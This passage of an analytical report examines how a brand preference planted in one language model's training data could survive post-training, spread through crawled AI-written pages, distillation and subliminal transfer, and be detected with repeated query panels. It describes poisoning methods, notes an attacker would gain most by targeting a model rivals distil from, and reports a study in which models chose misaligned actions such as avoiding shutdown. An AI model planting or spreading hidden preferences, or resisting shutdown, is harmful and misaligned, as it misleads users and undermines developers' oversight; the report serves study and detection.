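Graf and colleagues' test with rival companies such as Boeing and Airbus is the experiment closest to the shoe example, and it used no trigger. Their five models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, they used 20 comparisons that the model hadn't trained on and measured how often it gave a higher probability to the sentence that favoured the planted brand.

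The planted text clearly shifted the scores of the base models, and the shift stayed roughly the same as the models got larger, particularly at the higher doses. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of the effect from larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the one with 709 million parameters. For example, if planted text had raised a base model's score from 50% to 90% and 15% of the effect remained, the assistant would score 56%.

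If this trend continued to much larger commercial models, little of the preference might survive. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear link to model size. The two studies used different planted text and post-training data. Neither tested models close to commercial scale, so it is unknown how much of a planted brand preference would survive in a commercial model.

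Whether a leaning survives may also depend on what a model learns in post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) planted expectations about how AI systems behave by adding about 1% synthetic documents to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The documents described AI systems acting either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends, such as avoiding shutdown, against its developers' wishes.

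| | No planted text | Text about AI behaving well | Text about AI behaving badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned choices, base model | 45% | 9% | 51% |
| Misaligned choices, base model, on topics the planted text didn't target | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| Misaligned choices after post-training, with a prompt asking for good behaviour | 34% | 9% | Below the model with no planted text |

All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The good expectations persisted, but the model with bad expectations ended up better behaved than the model without planted text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. They also report that some other ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

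The post-training data included safety examples, which push in broadly the same direction as the documents about well-behaved AI. As with the river metaphor, a planted leaning did better when the model's other training supported it. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary post-training to push a model toward or away from Airbus, so its effect on a brand preference may depend on whether the fine-tuning data happen to include advice about that kind of product.

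### When one model trains on another's answers

All these planted preferences reached the models through text that openly stated them. Distillation can pass on a preference in the same way if the teacher model's answers recommend Brand B. The teacher and student then need only a language in common. A developer can look for such answers and remove them.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a form of transfer that this kind of filtering doesn't stop, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers that don't mention cats. A "student" model trained on these lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Alibaba's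 Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect was largely confined to cases in which the teacher and the student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation rests on that shared start, and a simplified version of it needs only a little algebra. Let the student have the original weights, and let the teacher have those weights plus a small change Δ, which contains its love of cats. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by Δ shows whether the two point the same way:

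$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. It usually moves toward it and may also pick up the preference for cats. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between the two models' outputs has nothing to do with cats, and the calculation no longer rules out a move away from the teacher's change.

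### Hidden transfer between unrelated models

Several follow-ups tested what happens when the teacher and the student come from different developers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used an ability instead of a preference as the hidden trait. Its teacher, a Qwen model that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, answered unrelated instructions, and students were trained on those answers. A student built on the same Qwen model improved its counting accuracy from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

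*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo and a Qwen model. It tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, with 5,000 answers for each combination. In most cases the students named the animal less often than before, and the Qwen student's rate for tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. Training on numbers may make a model name these animals less often in general, which could hide slight transfer.

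*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a preference passed weakly between models from different developers. A Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same one million number sequences, all generated by a Qwen teacher that loved cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run, but smaller runs with two repeats showed the same gap.

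Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic test, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open base models whose pretraining differed in known ways, including the random starting weights, the order of the training text, and the text itself. This let them examine each factor separately, although models described as "the same" usually share all of them. They trained each student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured a particular animal, and trained control students on numbers from a model without that preference.

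Because the effect depended heavily on the training settings, the researchers ran many combinations and counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control did:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting numbers, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
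| Pythia, different starting numbers and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting numbers, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different starting numbers, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, different starting numbers and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Hidden transfer was possible in every case, including between Pythia and OLMo, which have different internal designs. In that pairing, 14% of students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than about 4%. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting model, but sharing one makes the effect much stronger. The median rise covers only the students that beat every control, so the typical student in the lower rows gained less than the median suggests.

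The OLMo rows also test whether shared pretraining text helps transfer. Among pairs with different starting weights, more students beat the controls when the two models had trained on the same text, and their median rise was larger. But the difference is small, and the researchers designed the test to detect transfer, not to compare its strength between rows. The result is at most a hint that models from two companies that use the same crawl data could pick up each other's hidden preferences slightly more easily.

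A teacher's preference evidently changes which numbers it tends to write, and a student can pick up part of the preference from those frequencies even if the order of the numbers means nothing. The researchers counted how often the teacher began a list with each number, then made new lists at random with the same frequencies. In three Pythia models, these artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer between a teacher and a student of the same model. In OLMo models they retained only 5% to 36%. In earlier studies of larger models that had undergone post-training, shuffling the numbers removed most of their effect.

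Tang and colleagues also tried a second kind of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Although the text didn't mention the animal, a teacher that favoured bears placed words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, the effect fell sharply, and between a small Pythia model and a larger one it almost disappeared. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, so a company that has only the text of a competitor's answers can't use it.

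These experiments are limited as evidence about commercial models. Most of the detailed work used a model with 160 million parameters. Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, which no company would accept in a product. The students trained on little besides one teacher's output, while a company would mix a competitor's text with much more data from other sources.

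Prose may carry hidden preferences between unrelated models better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences crossed model families through prose that had been filtered to remove signs of the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a third, by Shah and colleagues, which found that influence passed to a different model more readily through natural language than through numbers.

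A teacher model can pass on a preference through text whose meaning doesn't support it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal paraphrased existing text without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

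A teacher model can reveal a preference in many more ways through prose than through numbers, and models from different companies have learned much the same associations between words. For example, an assistant that favours Brand B might emphasise soft cushioning whenever it writes about shoes, because reviewers praise Brand B for it. Removing every mention of Brand B would leave those remarks in the training text.

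## How one planted preference could reach many models

In the distillation experiments, the researchers gave the student model its teacher's text directly. For a preference to pass between competing companies, text from one company's assistant first has to get into the other's training data. This could happen through the open web, if people publish the assistant's text and a crawler collects the pages, or through distillation, if a rival collects the assistant's answers and trains a model on them. Companies and researchers have documented parts of both routes, but the claim that a planted preference for Brand B would survive either one from start to finish is an inference.

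### The route through the web

Suppose one company's assistant has a planted preference for Brand B, and a shop owner asks it for an article on running shoes for beginners. If the assistant puts Brand B at the top and the shop owner posts the article without changing that, the preference starts to spread through the web.

AI-written pages are probably common. According to *AI Search Collapse*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, AI systems now write as many new articles as people do. Graphite also collected the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering about 1,000 questions and ran them through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. GPTZero flagged 38.9% of them in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The June figure was 45.8% for questions that compare products, businesses or places, and 27.5% for more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand. So AI may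 write an unusually large share of the pages that advise people what to buy, which is where a planted brand preference would show.

These percentages are a poor guide to the web as a whole. Graphite counted pages as AI-generated even when GPTZero rated them a mix of human and AI writing, and such detectors make mistakes. The pages ChatGPT cites are also not a random sample, and the rise between January and June could partly reflect a change in how it selects them.

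An AI-written page may not repeat the AI's opinion. A shop that sells Brand C will ask for an article praising Brand C, and the assistant will normally write one. Only people who leave the choice of brand to the assistant pass on its preference, and nobody knows how many people do this.

A crawler then has to collect the page. Common Crawl is the most likely one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and apparently many other developers use its data, though not necessarily the same version.

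The page also has to get through the developers' filters. A fluent buying guide would probably pass the ones that Dolma 3 uses, whoever wrote it. Removing duplicates would leave one copy of an article that fifty sites had reposted, but if fifty shop owners each asked a model for their own article, they would get fifty different texts with the same recommendation. Some developers may also screen out AI-written text, which would weaken this route, but any pages the detector missed would still carry the preference.

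Even if several developers train on the article, it may not change what their assistants recommend. In experiments with planted brand comparisons, the text shifted the preferences of small base models, but the studies found different amounts of that shift remaining after post-training. Those experiments used text written to praise one brand. Articles written by an assistant with a planted preference would promote Brand B less consistently, since many would mention it only in passing or not at all.

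### A shorter loop through search

An assistant that searches the web can pick up a preference for Brand B from a published article immediately, without any training. Graphite simulated a version of this in which a model repeatedly read its own writing.

In one simulation, GPT-5.2 answered the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" ten times, using a set of web pages as references. The researchers had the model turn one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and asked the question ten more times. After five such rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc went from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, who had appeared often at first, disappeared.

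Graphite ran 1,528 simulations with three models and three ways of replacing the pages, and 79.6% ended with essentially the same answer every time. In a control without any of the model's own articles, the answers stayed as varied as before. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the references would predict, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Graphite thinks a model favours its own answer written in its own style.

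Nobody had planted a preference for any streamer in the Twitch simulation, and nine repeats ended with different sets of survivors. Chance seems to decide which names win when every run starts from the same pages. A model that already leaned toward Brand B would write more articles that name it, so Brand B would be more likely to win, though Graphite did not test this.

The simulations also exaggerate the speed of the process. No people published new articles during the runs, and in two of the three versions the researchers always put the model's own articles among its references. The third version was more realistic because software searched a growing pool that still contained the original pages. The most important limitation for spread between companies is that each model read its own writing and not a competitor's. If models favour their own style, another company's article might influence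 them less. However, Graphite mentions separate research in which different models that drew on a shared database became more alike over time.

### What companies say about rivals training on their models

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it could pass on a planted preference without going through the web. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes as legitimate. Disputes arise when companies collect a competitor's answers without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms contain similar limits.

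In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had extended the accusation to seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
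| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | no total (bought transcripts from data vendors) | not stated |

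Anthropic makes its most specific claim about Alibaba. It describes a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and a process that turned the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning. It says these examples helped train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before giving a final answer. OpenAI linked the core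 of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms, but it hasn't published the underlying records. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users during the busiest days, but according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI didn't say what share of the requests succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports.

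In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge if the Chinese company had trained on answers from OpenAI. After American security agencies issued a warning in September, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

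The newest accusation has the weakest support. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that both companies relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train their latest models. The article notes that similar answers alone don't prove distillation.

In some cases, the evidence comes from the people who did the training rather than from accusations. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary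 of the same review, reports that Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. These papers establish that one developer's answers do reach another developer's models, but not that the material affected Alibaba's commercial assistants.

American companies may also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's answers, which remains unproven, text influenced by Claude would have reached an American competitor through a Chinese one.

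### What the collected answers contain

A preference for Brand B can pass openly only if the collected answers mention shoes, and most of them probably don't. The campaigns Anthropic describes mainly targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Even a million programming exchanges might not include a recommendation for a running shoe.

Some of the collected text comes from ordinary use. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. These collections could include shopping questions, although Anthropic's examples concern surveillance, computer systems and company documents.

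The forwarding could also distort measurements of agreement between models. If a customer asked Claude and Kimi which shoes to buy, and Moonshot forwarded the Kimi request to Claude, both answers would come from the same model. A study that queried both services during those ten days could have recorded this as a preference shared by two models, even if Kimi had never trained on Claude's text.

A rival can also use a model to grade answers instead of writing them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to score answers against a list of criteria so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and Zhipu used it to judge other models' answers and filter training data. If a grader with a planted preference gave slightly higher marks to shoe advice that names Brand B, the new model would learn to name Brand B, and its developer would find no text by the grader in the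 training data. This mechanism is plausible given how reinforcement learning works and the earlier finding that judges favour answers like their own, but these disclosures contain no example of it.

The person who requests the answers has some control over the opinions in them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be acceptable under Chinese censorship. The views in such replies come from the instructions, not from the model. A company that asked for 10,000 sample conversations recommending Brand C would likewise get them, even from an assistant that favours Brand B.

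If the collected text never mentions shoes, the preference could spread only through the hidden transfer seen in the animal experiments, which was much weaker between unrelated models. The companies in the table would mostly be training their own models, which start from different weights than Claude's. A programming dataset is therefore unlikely to pass on a shoe preference, but the experiments don't rule it out.

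Developers have also begun to restrict what rivals can collect. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and IBTimes UK reports an early Anthropic estimate that the company's new safeguards cut the data rivals harvest by 90% to 99%. Such measures mainly protect the reasoning. They would do less to stop somebody from buying logs of ordinary conversations, which contain the model's final answers, including its recommendations.

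### An illustrative model of the spread

The arithmetic below is this report's own illustration of how far a planted preference might spread, using assumed numbers chosen for simplicity.

Five developers each train a new version of their assistant at the same time. Model *i* recommends Brand B to beginners with probability *x*ᵢ. Its next version recommends it with probability

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = (1-c-d)\,h + c\,m + d\,x_T$$

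Here *h* is the rate at which people recommend Brand B in the text they write, *m* is the average rate across the five current models, and *x*_T is the rate of the model whose answers the developer distils. The weight *c* is the influence of crawled model-written text, *d* is the influence of distilled answers, and human text has the remaining weight. The formula is based on the assumption that a new assistant recommends Brand B exactly as often as its training text does, weighted in these proportions.

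Suppose *h* is 0.10, meaning that one person in ten recommends Brand B, and all five models start at the same rate. Someone then plants a preference in one model, which raises its rate to 0.60 for one generation. The average rate across the five models becomes (0.60 + 4 × 0.10)/5 = 0.20.

With *c* = 0.3 and no distillation, a developer's new training text might contain 1,000 recommendations for beginners. People wrote 700 of them, of which 70 name Brand B. The five models wrote the other 300, 60 each. The model with the planted preference names Brand B in 36 of its 60, and the other four models name it in 6 each, for a total of 60. Brand B therefore appears in 130 of the 1,000 recommendations, so every new model recommends it with probability 0.13. This includes the model that was at 0.60, if its developer retrains it on clean data like everyone else's.

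In the next generation, human text contributes 0.07 and model-written text contributes 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.039, for a total of 0.109. The generation after that is at about 0.103. The excess over 0.10 shrinks to 30% of its previous size each time because human text keeps bringing the rate back toward 0.10.

The outcome is different if the planted model stays at 0.60, perhaps because its developer never notices. If *y* is the rate at which the other four settle, then

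$$y = 0.07 + 0.3 \times \frac{0.60 + 4y}{5} = 0.106 + 0.24\,y$$

so *y* = 0.106/0.76, or about 0.14. If the four also distil from the planted model with *d* = 0.2, human text has a weight of only 0.5, and

$$y = 0.05 + 0.3 \times \frac{0.60 + 4y}{5} + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.206 + 0.24\,y$$

which gives *y* = 0.206/0.76, or about 0.27. The table shows the rate of the four other models in each generation.

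| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted for one generation, web only | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.10 |
| Planted for one generation, web and distillation | 0.230 | 0.139 | 0.118 | 0.10 |
| Planted permanently, web only | 0.130 | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.14 |
| Planted permanently, web and distillation | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.27 |

In the rows with distillation, the planted model's own developer doesn't distil from anyone.

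For *n* developers and a planted model that stays at rate *P*, the long-run result is

$$y - h = \frac{c/n + d}{1 - c + c/n}\,(P - h)$$

The web's contribution, *c*, is divided by the number of developers because the planted model writes only a fraction of the model-written text. Distillation's contribution, *d*, is not divided, because each rival that distils from the planted model gets its answers undiluted. In this mathematical model, an attacker who can reach only one assistant would do best to pick one that other companies distil from. If the campaigns in Anthropic's table are real, Claude is one such assistant.

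The assumption of equal shares of the web is also a simplification. If many more people used the planted assistant for writing, so that it produced half of all model-written recommendations, the other four assistants would settle at 0.16/0.85, or about 0.19, even without distillation.

Crawls also keep old pages. If half of the model-written text in each training set came from the generation before last, a single planted generation would produce rates of 0.115, 0.117 and 0.105 in the next three generations, instead of 0.130, 0.109 and 0.103. The total excess would be the same, but it would last longer. A company that corrected its assistant quickly might see the effect on its competitors only after the correction.

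Graphite's figures cover recent pages that ChatGPT cites, while training text also includes older pages, books and post-training material, so a share of two model-written texts in five doesn't mean that *c* is 0.4. For shoe advice, *d* could be close to zero if a rival collects only programming answers, or much higher than 0.2 if it buys a large set of shopping conversations and fine-tunes on little else.

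The excess shrinks at each step when assistants distil from one another in a chain that starts with the planted model. With *d* = 0.2 and no influence from the web, an excess of 0.50 in the planted model becomes 0.10 in the next and 0.02 in the one after. A chain such as the alleged one from Claude through Kimi to Inkling would pass on only a faint trace of the preference, unless one of the developers relied heavily on distilled text.

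### Models that exaggerate what they learned

Real models often state a leaning more often than they learned it. A low temperature does this, and fine-tuning did something similar to the favourite metaphors in the experiments by Fortier and colleagues. To include it, the average *m* in the formula gives way to a sharpened version:

$$s(m) = \frac{m^k}{m^k + (1-m)^k}$$

With *k* = 1, nothing changes. With *k* = 2, a rate of 0.60 becomes 0.69 and a rate of 0.10 becomes 0.012. With only two brands, *k* has the same effect as a temperature of 1/*k*. Sharpening raises the rate for a brand that more than half of the text recommends and lowers it for one that less than half recommends.

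Suppose that all five models are equal and there is no distillation. They stop changing when

$$x = (1-c)\,h + c\,s(x)$$

The number of resting points this equation has depends largely on *c* × *k*. The curve *s* is steepest at one half, where its slope is *k*, so a small difference in the models' current rate becomes at most *c* × *k* times as large in the next generation. If *c* × *k* is below 1, every difference shrinks, so the models end up at the same point wherever they started, and a temporary campaign can't have a permanent effect.

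With *h* = 0.10, *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 2, the product *ck* is 0.6 and the resting point is about 0.072. That is lower than the rate in human text, because the models' exaggeration makes recommendations of an already rarely recommended brand even rarer.

If *c* × *k* is above 1, the equation may have two stable values, and the models' history determines which one they reach. Suppose Brand B is already popular (*h* = 0.45), the models exaggerate strongly (*k* = 10), and *c* is still 0.3. The models can then settle at about 0.315 or about 0.61, depending on whether they start below or above about 0.52. If a campaign pushed all five models above that threshold and then stopped, they would move to about 0.61 and stay there, even though people's recommendations had never changed.

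Planting a preference in one model wouldn't be enough to make it last. If the other four models are at 0.315 and the planted one goes to 0.60 for a single generation, the average rises only to about 0.37, and all five fall back. An unpopular brand would be even harder to turn into a permanent favourite this way. A high resting point has to lie above 0.5, since sharpening lowers any rate below that. With *h* = 0.10, the highest rate the formula allows is 0.10 × (1 − *c*) + *c*, which exceeds 0.5 only if *c* is more than 4/9. So crawled model text would need nearly half of the total influence, however much the models exaggerated.

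The formula treats all the other brands as one rival, so it understates Brand B's share when the competition is divided. If Brand B leads with 30% of the recommendations and four rivals have 17.5% each, sharpening the five shares separately with *k* = 2 raises Brand B to 42%, while the two-brand formula lowers it to 16%. In a market with many similar brands, a small planted lead could therefore be enough to start the growth.

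Sharpening the average is another simplification, because when the models differ, sharpening each model's rate before averaging gives a different result. In the example with *h* = 0.10 and *k* = 2, a model planted at 0.60 for one generation raises the next generation's rate to 0.083 if the average is sharpened and to 0.113 if each model's rate is sharpened first. With either method, the rate then returns to 0.072.

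### A similar model of people and a shared assistant

The illustration keeps human text fixed, but people who use assistants may start to write like them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this for writing style (word choice and sentence patterns), but not for opinions or brands. In the model, each writer has a preferred style, *r*ᵢ, and a conformity, λᵢ, between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly the writer follows the assistant. All the writers use one assistant, which its developer keeps updating on a weighted average of their writing.

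Thejaswi and colleagues prove that if nobody conforms completely, the writers and the assistant settle down, with the assistant's style at

$$q^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i}{1-\sum_i w_i\lambda_i}$$

where *w*ᵢ is writer *i*'s share of the training text. The assistant's original style doesn't appear in this formula. If somebody had planted a stylistic habit in the first version, it would eventually disappear, just as the one-generation preference for Brand B does. The writers' own preferences act as an anchor in the same way that *h* does.

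The anchor can be slow to take effect. The time limit that Thejaswi and colleagues derive grows when writers conform more or change their habits more slowly, and when the assistant keeps more of its previous style at each update. If every writer conformed completely, the formula would be 0/0 and there would be no anchor. The shoe model also has no anchor when *c* + *d* = 1. Without human text, five models that averaged 0.20 and learned only from one another would keep that average forever.

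The higher the writers' conformity, the closer together they end up. For example, two writers with equal weight might prefer to use a phrase in 10% and 50% of the places where it fits. If both have a conformity of 0.8, the assistant settles at 30%, and the writers at 26% and 34%. The gap between the writers shrinks from 40 points to 8, but the assistant's rate is still the average of their original preferences.

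When conformity differs, the people who conform least have the most influence. Applying the formula to brands, which the paper doesn't do, shows what this could mean for a campaign. Suppose nine writers would recommend Brand B 10% of the time if left alone, and have a conformity of 0.5. A tenth writer, paid by the maker of Brand B, always recommends it and never conforms. All ten have equal weight, so

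$$q^* = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 1}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.145}{0.55} \approx 0.26$$

The ten writers' own preferences average only 0.19. The assistant ends up above that because the nine unpaid writers partly repeat its recommendations, and it then learns from them. The paid writer, like the model that stays at 0.60 in the shoe example, has a fixed preference and so permanently influences those whose preferences change.

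## How a shared planted preference could be detected

If a campaign raises the rate at which one assistant recommends Brand B from 10% to 60%, that assistant will stand out from its four rivals. If the preference then spreads until all five recommend Brand B 14% of the time, comparing them with one another won't reveal it, because they agree. Item response models have the same limitation when all the language models in the data are alike. Detecting a shared preference requires a point of comparison outside the current models.

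### References outside the current models

A survey of runners is the most direct point of comparison. If 14% of them also recommend Brand B, the models' answers need no special explanation. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because models differ from people in many ways that nobody planted. For example, 66% of the American students whose word lists Parikh used named the United States as a country, but only two of 820 model answers did. A monitor that flagged every such gap would constantly raise false alarms. The survey would also miss some real gaps if participants asked a chatbot for their answers.

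Search results show what web pages currently recommend, regardless of what the models learned in training. But AI systems write many of the pages that assistants cite, so search results may already reflect the models' preference. Search results saved before the suspected campaign would be a more reliable baseline.

Older models may be the best comparison for detecting a planted preference. A model whose training data ended before the campaign to plant it began can't have learned from that campaign, and it can answer the same question in the same form as its successors. But companies withdraw old models, and Parikh notes that outsiders can no longer measure those through commercial services. Anyone can keep a copy of an openly released model. For other withdrawn models, only saved answers remain, and these help only if someone asked the relevant question before the model was withdrawn.

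A model trained on different data would also work, but models from different companies may share training data. The safest choice is a model whose developer publishes the training text, such as OLMo 3. Researchers could also train two small models, one with the suspect pages and one without, and compare them. This is the only approach here that directly tests whether the pages cause the preference, although a small model may react to them differently from a commercial one.

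Comparing a single model's answers in different languages might also help detect a planted preference. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports that models asked to pick a word have different favourites in different languages. "Serendipity" is the favourite only in English, while in Japanese and Polish it is the word for "cat". If brand preferences also depend on the language, a campaign that posts only in English might change a model's English answers but not its Japanese ones.

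### The same questions at every release

Saved answers are most useful if someone collects them routinely. Parikh's assays are a cheap way to do this. He sends the same questions to models from many companies and can send them again whenever a company releases a new model. At September 2026 prices, the assays run through APIs cost a median of three cents per model.

A monitor first has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Parikh asked 41 models the 31 original census questions in July 2026 and again in September and October. He measured the difference between the two rounds with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions of answers and 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common. The divergence averaged 0.031 bits per question, compared with 0.028 between two random halves of the same answers. The most common answer changed for only two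 questions, from sapphire to diamond for a gemstone and from ant to butterfly for an insect. Because existing models gave nearly the same answers three months apart, a much larger change is likely to come from a new release.

The wording of the questions has to stay the same. When Parikh asked for a brand recommendation without the instruction to reply with one name, the models' most common brand changed in 31% of his 42 categories. Other rewordings mattered less. In a test with 14 models, they left the most common brand unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories.

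A company can also change its assistant's answers without retraining it. Of 25 models that let users turn off reasoning before an answer, 22 gave more conventional one-word answers with reasoning on. If a company changed whether reasoning is on by default between two rounds of questions, the panel would show a shift unrelated to training data.

Published questions may end up in training text, and Parikh recommends adding new ones alongside the fixed set. New questions have no earlier answers for comparison, so a monitor might do better to keep some questions unpublished from the start. Each company would still receive the unpublished questions whenever the monitor queried its model.

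### How many answers a panel needs

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a change that is real, and 5% significance, which is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If an assistant recommends Brand B at a rate of *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of answers needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

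The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

In the illustrative model of the spread, a permanently planted preference in one assistant raised the other four from 0.10 to 0.1395 through the web, and to about 0.27 if they also distilled from it. For the web-only rise, the numerator of the fraction is about 1.65 and the denominator about 0.00156, so detecting it takes roughly 1,060 answers before the change and another 1,060 after it.

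| Change in the rate for Brand B | Answers in each period, testing one brand | Answers in each period, testing 1,000 brands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | about 1,060 | about 3,200 |
| 0.10 to 0.27 | about 80 | about 250 |

The last column applies when nobody knows in advance which brand to suspect. Testing 1,000 brands at 5% significance would produce about 50 false alarms even if no preference had changed. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which raises the constant 1.96 to about 4.06. Each answer can be used to test every brand in its category, so the monitor needs 3,200 answers per product category, not per brand.

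Existing panels are much too small to detect such a preference. Parikh asked each model for a brand recommendation eight times per category. Brand B would appear in an average of 0.8 of those eight answers at a rate of 0.10, and in 1.1 at a rate of 0.14. Even a rise from zero to four of the eight answers wouldn't be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08, Fisher's exact test).

Price is not the main obstacle. If three cents buys about 124 one-word answers, as many as each model gave in the first census, then 3,200 answers in each of 42 categories would cost a little over $30 per model. Models that reason at length would cost more. For openly released models, researchers can read the probability of each brand directly, as Parikh did, instead of sampling thousands of answers.

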